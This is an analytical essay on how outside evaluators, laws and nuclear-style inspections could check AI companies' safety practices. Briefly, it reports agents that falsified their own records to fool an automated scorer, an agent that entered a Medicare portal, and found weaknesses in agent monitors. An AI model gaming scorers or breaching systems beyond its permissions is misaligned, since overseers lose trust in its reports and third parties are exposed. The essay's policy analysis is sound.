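Evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) noted that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Evaluators working under such terms need the company's permission to warn anyone outside it.

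METR and Redwood Research had more freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. Under an agreement of 29 July, their three researchers were to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They spent six, over three visits, because the first data they received was incomplete. According to METR, OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 largely complete records of the agents that had used the message board. The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI employees in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had taken out of use.

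The agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They were not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its own investigation was sound. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, four days before the last visit ended, but METR had no mandate to ask about it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

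METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August. OpenAI therefore couldn't pressure METR by withholding payment, but it could decline to invite METR back. METR's researchers admit in a footnote that they were aware of this and worried that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their position resembled that of an employee afraid of losing a job, except that they risked losing future access.

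### The September promises and the White House accord

In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. On 12 September Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea", as Koch and two co-authors recall, and many people took this as a promise that OpenAI would do the same.

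On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

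The last layer could help with warnings that stop below the board, because an auditor who reports to directors doesn't have to go through the executive who wants the launch. But the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and much of what the auditor examines. News accounts of the two-page text mention no duty to publish the results. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

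### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions in the negotiations.

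UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. In the earlier model, this lowers the chance of retaliation, because an employee knows she is allowed to answer METR's questions. OpenAI's staff had no such assurance after the October dismissals.

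OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR's first project covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Mikita Balesni recalls asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" in his last week at OpenAI, when outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access.

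| Work | What the evaluator can examine | What the company can do to the published result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, with and without safeguards, and its raw reasoning | Approve or refuse it |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied; nine employees | Redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Most systems open to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Redact narrow categories, which METR can dispute |
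| SecureBio at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Approve or refuse it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; some researchers | Request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; refuse to confirm what employees said |

The last entry in the table could matter a great deal to a frightened employee. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm, for example, that a test ran with some of its tools switched off, OpenAI learns that somebody mentioned it. The question can reveal the source, as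 in the audits that Richter and Kusner studied.

### How far evaluators can be trusted to find the problem

Gyges doubts that METR can meaningfully check Anthropic. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people there. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, since almost anyone who can judge the work knows the people doing it. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority is a more serious problem. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators keep permanent inspectors, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

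Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such arrangements. Accenture's specialists may do honest work, but their employer could lose a client if they publish unfavorable findings.

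Evaluators have nonetheless published some unfavorable findings. In May, METR (2026) released a review which found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, outside researchers found new weaknesses in the systems each company uses to monitor its own agents, and both companies let them announce this.

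Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who examined OpenAI's transcripts, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argues that an accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but AI companies rarely make precise claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She wants the underlying evidence made public so that researchers can develop such methods. If she is right, an auditor's approval could reassure people more than it should.

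Companies also have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Its published precautions (2026) include regular reviews of who can see what and at least one security audit a year.

Evaluators are best at overcoming divided knowledge. METR's team could connect hundreds of transcripts into an account that no single OpenAI employee seems to have had. Within the agreed scope, evaluators also make corporate silence harder to maintain. They help with fear only if staff will talk to them. METR proposed in October that companies allow private interviews with employees, and how the evaluator picks them matters. Suppose five of a company's 2,000 employees know that a test was faulty. If the evaluator interviews 100 people at random, it has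 about a 23% chance of reaching at least one of the five (1 − 0.95^5). Interviewing the whole team that ran the test would almost certainly reach them, but the company could then guess more easily who had talked.

### What the law makes companies report

A company can refuse an outside evaluator, but it must comply with the law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act and code of practice. The table draws mainly on that comparison.

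| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must a company report an incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What must it say about internal use? | Summaries of its risk assessments, normally every quarter | The same | A general safety framework; a detailed report only when the model reaches the market |
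| Who checks? | Nobody independent | Nobody independent | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it to California.

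It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack counts as deceiving the developer. Some agents falsified entries in their own records, but METR found that, in the cases it saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer and didn't mention fooling people. A company's lawyers would have to decide within 15 days whether this counts, and they would have a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't.

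Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment. One is that the laws' scope is unclear. Under both state laws, some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. The EU Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and it can be hard to say where research ends when a company uses a model to build its next one.

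Timing is another problem. These laws suit a product that a company releases once and leaves alone, but a company can keep changing an internal model. If staff retrain it every week, it will have changed about 13 times between two quarterly summaries. Neither state law says which changes require an update, and under the EU code the company decides whether a change is material.

The last gap is that regulators don't know what to ask for. Internal models don't attract the complaints, reviews and independent tests that models on sale do. New York will require developers to register but not to list their internal models. California receives summaries of risk assessments without the test results behind them, so a regulator who suspected that a summary was wrong would have little to compare it with.

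The penalties don't make up for this. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company thinks the state has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine for hiding it is at most $100,000, less than a fifth of a typical Anthropic engineer's yearly pay. Fear of bad publicity probably deters companies more than the fine does.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model without the company choosing or inviting them. These experts can be given access to the model, including its source code, but the AI Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. The EU's code of practice also asks companies to give their own outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that it doesn't specify what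 "appropriate" means in practice.

### What a fuller report would contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, published in April 2026, tries to fill in what the laws leave vague by proposing questions under four headings. On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones and what share of its internal computing they use. On usage, it would report how long models work without human direction and how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews. On safety, it would describe its monitoring and whether anyone has tried to defeat it. On governance, it would state what staff may not use the models for and roughly how many people have access.

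The public would get short or redacted versions, while regulators and trusted third parties would receive the details through secure channels. Some facts, such as which family a model belongs to, could become public after a short delay. Companies would report test scores with every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. According to the proposal, redaction can't remove every objection, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads. That possibility gives companies a reason to resist the proposal, but it is also a large part of the proposal's value.

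SB 53 already has a sensible rule on redactions in the documents companies must publish. A company that removes trade secrets or security details must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator or court can later check whether the company redacted honestly.

Compulsory disclosure is meant to counter corporate silence, but it can reveal only what the company's reporting staff know. In the hypothetical case of the faulty hacking test, the company would report the low score in good faith. A longer disclosure form would not change this unless the company had to state how the test had departed from the plan.

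Confidential reports can also move secrecy from companies to the government. California treats these reports much like employees' warnings, keeping them out of public records and, from 2027, publishing only an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. The European Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI had told it about the German wiki. Some of this secrecy protects victims and trade secrets, but the public can't tell whether a regulator ignored warnings without knowing which ones the regulator received.

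### Compliance reviews and what staff tell reviewers

Large developers in California must now follow their own safety frameworks, so someone has to check whether they do. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that companies hire an outside reviewer to do this. The reviewer checks whether the company did what it promised, not whether the promises were good enough. A reviewer should therefore catch a test that staff skipped, but could easily miss one that they ran badly unless the reviewer reads the logs or somebody mentions the problem.

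Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that people work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't told senior managers. But they list employee self-censorship among the practical obstacles. They think companies can reduce these obstacles with methods auditors already use, such as choosing a competent reviewer, monitoring the reviewer and appointing someone inside the company to coordinate the review.

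Some of these methods could backfire when reviewers are looking for fear. If a company coordinator arranges the interviews, the company knows who met the reviewer and for how long. Homewood and colleagues also expect that legal teams may need to oversee which documents reviewers see. This protects secrets, and the concern about leaks is reasonable, since a study they cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. But an employee who has just watched a lawyer check the documents will probably choose her words carefully. Managers may also brief staff before the reviewer arrives, and even well-meant advice to "answer only the question" makes employees less likely to mention the tools that were switched off.

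The cheapest version of the proposal would not reveal fear, because a large accounting firm would look mainly at published documents and organisation charts. The company would announce only that a review had taken place. The middle version adds interviews with staff. The most thorough version also adds technical records and a published summary, and delays some launches until the company complies in key areas.

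### How the nuclear regulator looks for fear

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats fear as a safety problem in its own right. Its May 1996 policy statement describes what it calls a safety-conscious work environment, where employees feel encouraged to raise concerns. Managers there promptly review each concern, rank it by its importance for safety, resolve it, and tell the person who raised it and other employees the outcome. The definition also covers futility, because a plant where nobody feared punishment but managers never responded to concerns would not meet it.

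Workers can take a concern to their employer or directly to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), through a hotline, by email or by talking to one of the inspectors who work at the plant full time. The NRC calls any unproven claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy an allegation. A panel of its staff can respond by sending inspectors, opening an investigation or asking the company to look into the claim and reply. Asking the company takes the NRC little work but may expose the source, so the panel has to consider whether the company could work out who complained. The NRC normally writes to the person who raised the concern within about 30 days, and again when it closes the case.

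A worker who says she was punished can seek a remedy from the Labor Department, and the NRC can separately fine the company. If she wants the NRC to investigate, it usually can't hide her identity, because investigating a dismissal requires naming the person dismissed.

Even when no one has complained, NRC inspectors ask workers whether they would report a safety concern, to whom, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so. They ask these questions during regular inspections of how a plant finds and fixes its problems. If the answers or a series of allegations suggest a problem, inspectors can return to interview people individually or in small groups. They can also compare departments and check what workers say against the plant's own records of concerns.

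When the NRC concludes that people in part of a plant are afraid to speak, it can send the company a public letter called a chilled work environment letter. In it, the NRC normally asks for a written plan, which it may discuss with the company at a public meeting. The letter carries no fine because the 1996 statement is a policy, and no regulation requires a company to have a good working atmosphere. Retaliation against a particular person is illegal, but the NRC can send the letter without proving that anyone was punished, as long as it has good evidence of what workers believe.

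### Watts Bar, 2016

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company, was preparing to start a second reactor at its Watts Bar plant when it received such a letter on 23 March 2016. After interviewing staff, the NRC concluded that operators did not feel they could raise safety concerns by every available route without fear of retaliation. It was also concerned that managers outside the control room were putting undue pressure on the licensed operators, who are legally responsible for running the reactor. An operator under that pressure may do something she thinks is unsafe rather than openly disagree with a manager, and then there is no complaint for anyone to find.

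TVA responded to the letter with a plan to improve the department, but the NRC took further action. In July 2017 TVA accepted a binding order covering the work environment at all three of its nuclear plants. The NRC had found that TVA was not fully carrying out a 2009 order that required it to review proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation. In November 2020 the NRC proposed fines of about $900,000 over a reactor start-up at Watts Bar in November 2015. It alleged that staff had broken procedures and later given the NRC inaccurate information.

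The letter came about four months after that start-up, and the proposed fines came five years after it. Asking people whether they are afraid is much faster than proving what their managers did. But such a letter rests on perceptions, so a manager may feel that the NRC has condemned the plant over rumours. The case also gives little evidence of how much the letter reduced fear. The 2017 order suggests that TVA kept its earlier promises less well once attention moved elsewhere.

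Inspectors can miss things even when they work on site. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through the steel lid of the reactor until only a thin lining remained, and nobody understood what was happening until repairs in 2002. People at the plant had seen deposits of the acid for years, so the problem was at least partly that they had grown used to a sign of danger, which questions about fear may not detect.

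The NRC publishes the number of allegations for each plant but keeps most details secret to protect sources, so outsiders can't easily check how well it handled the allegations. In a 2017 report, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the agency held plants like Watts Bar to a standard it didn't meet itself, citing surveys in which NRC employees said they were reluctant to raise concerns.

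### An inspection at an AI company

Nobody has comparable powers over AI companies. The closest equivalent in the United States may be the Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide inquiry, which Tom's Guide mentions. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, but it normally deals with consumer protection and competition. An embedded evaluator could ask the NRC's questions if the company agreed.

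AI companies could copy a way of choosing evaluators from nuclear power. In October 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where workers had complained of retaliation for years, to bring in an independent organisation to oversee how it treated employees' concerns. The owner paid the organisation, but the NRC had to approve the choice. A similar rule would address much of the objection to Accenture without requiring a government to hire its own AI experts.

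AI companies could also adopt the check that TVA neglected. Before a company dismissed anyone who had raised a safety concern, a panel from outside that person's chain of command would review how the company had treated others who broke the same rule. OpenAI could show the panel evidence that it won't publish. Such a review would not have satisfied everyone about the October dismissals, but it would have produced a written reason at the time.

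An inspector who expects employees to lie about being afraid can use a survey technique called randomised response. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" regardless of the truth. If it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she has withheld a safety concern for fear of punishment. A "yes" reveals little about her, since the coin may have forced it. If nobody has withheld a concern out of fear, about half of the staff will say "yes". If 60% do, about 20% have kept quiet out of fear, because the extra ten percentage points come only from the half who tossed tails.

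This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 200 employees, the true figure in this example could plausibly be from 6% to 34%, while with 2,000 it would be between 16% and 24%. The method would work across a whole frontier AI company but not for a safety team of 15, where interviews are the only practical choice.

Interviews could also test Korbak's claim that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. An inspector could ask safety staff at OpenAI whether they understand the rules on contact with evaluators and whether they have stopped answering questions since 1 October. The inspector wouldn't have to decide who leaked what. If many had stopped, OpenAI would have a safety problem to fix even if it had been right to dismiss all three.
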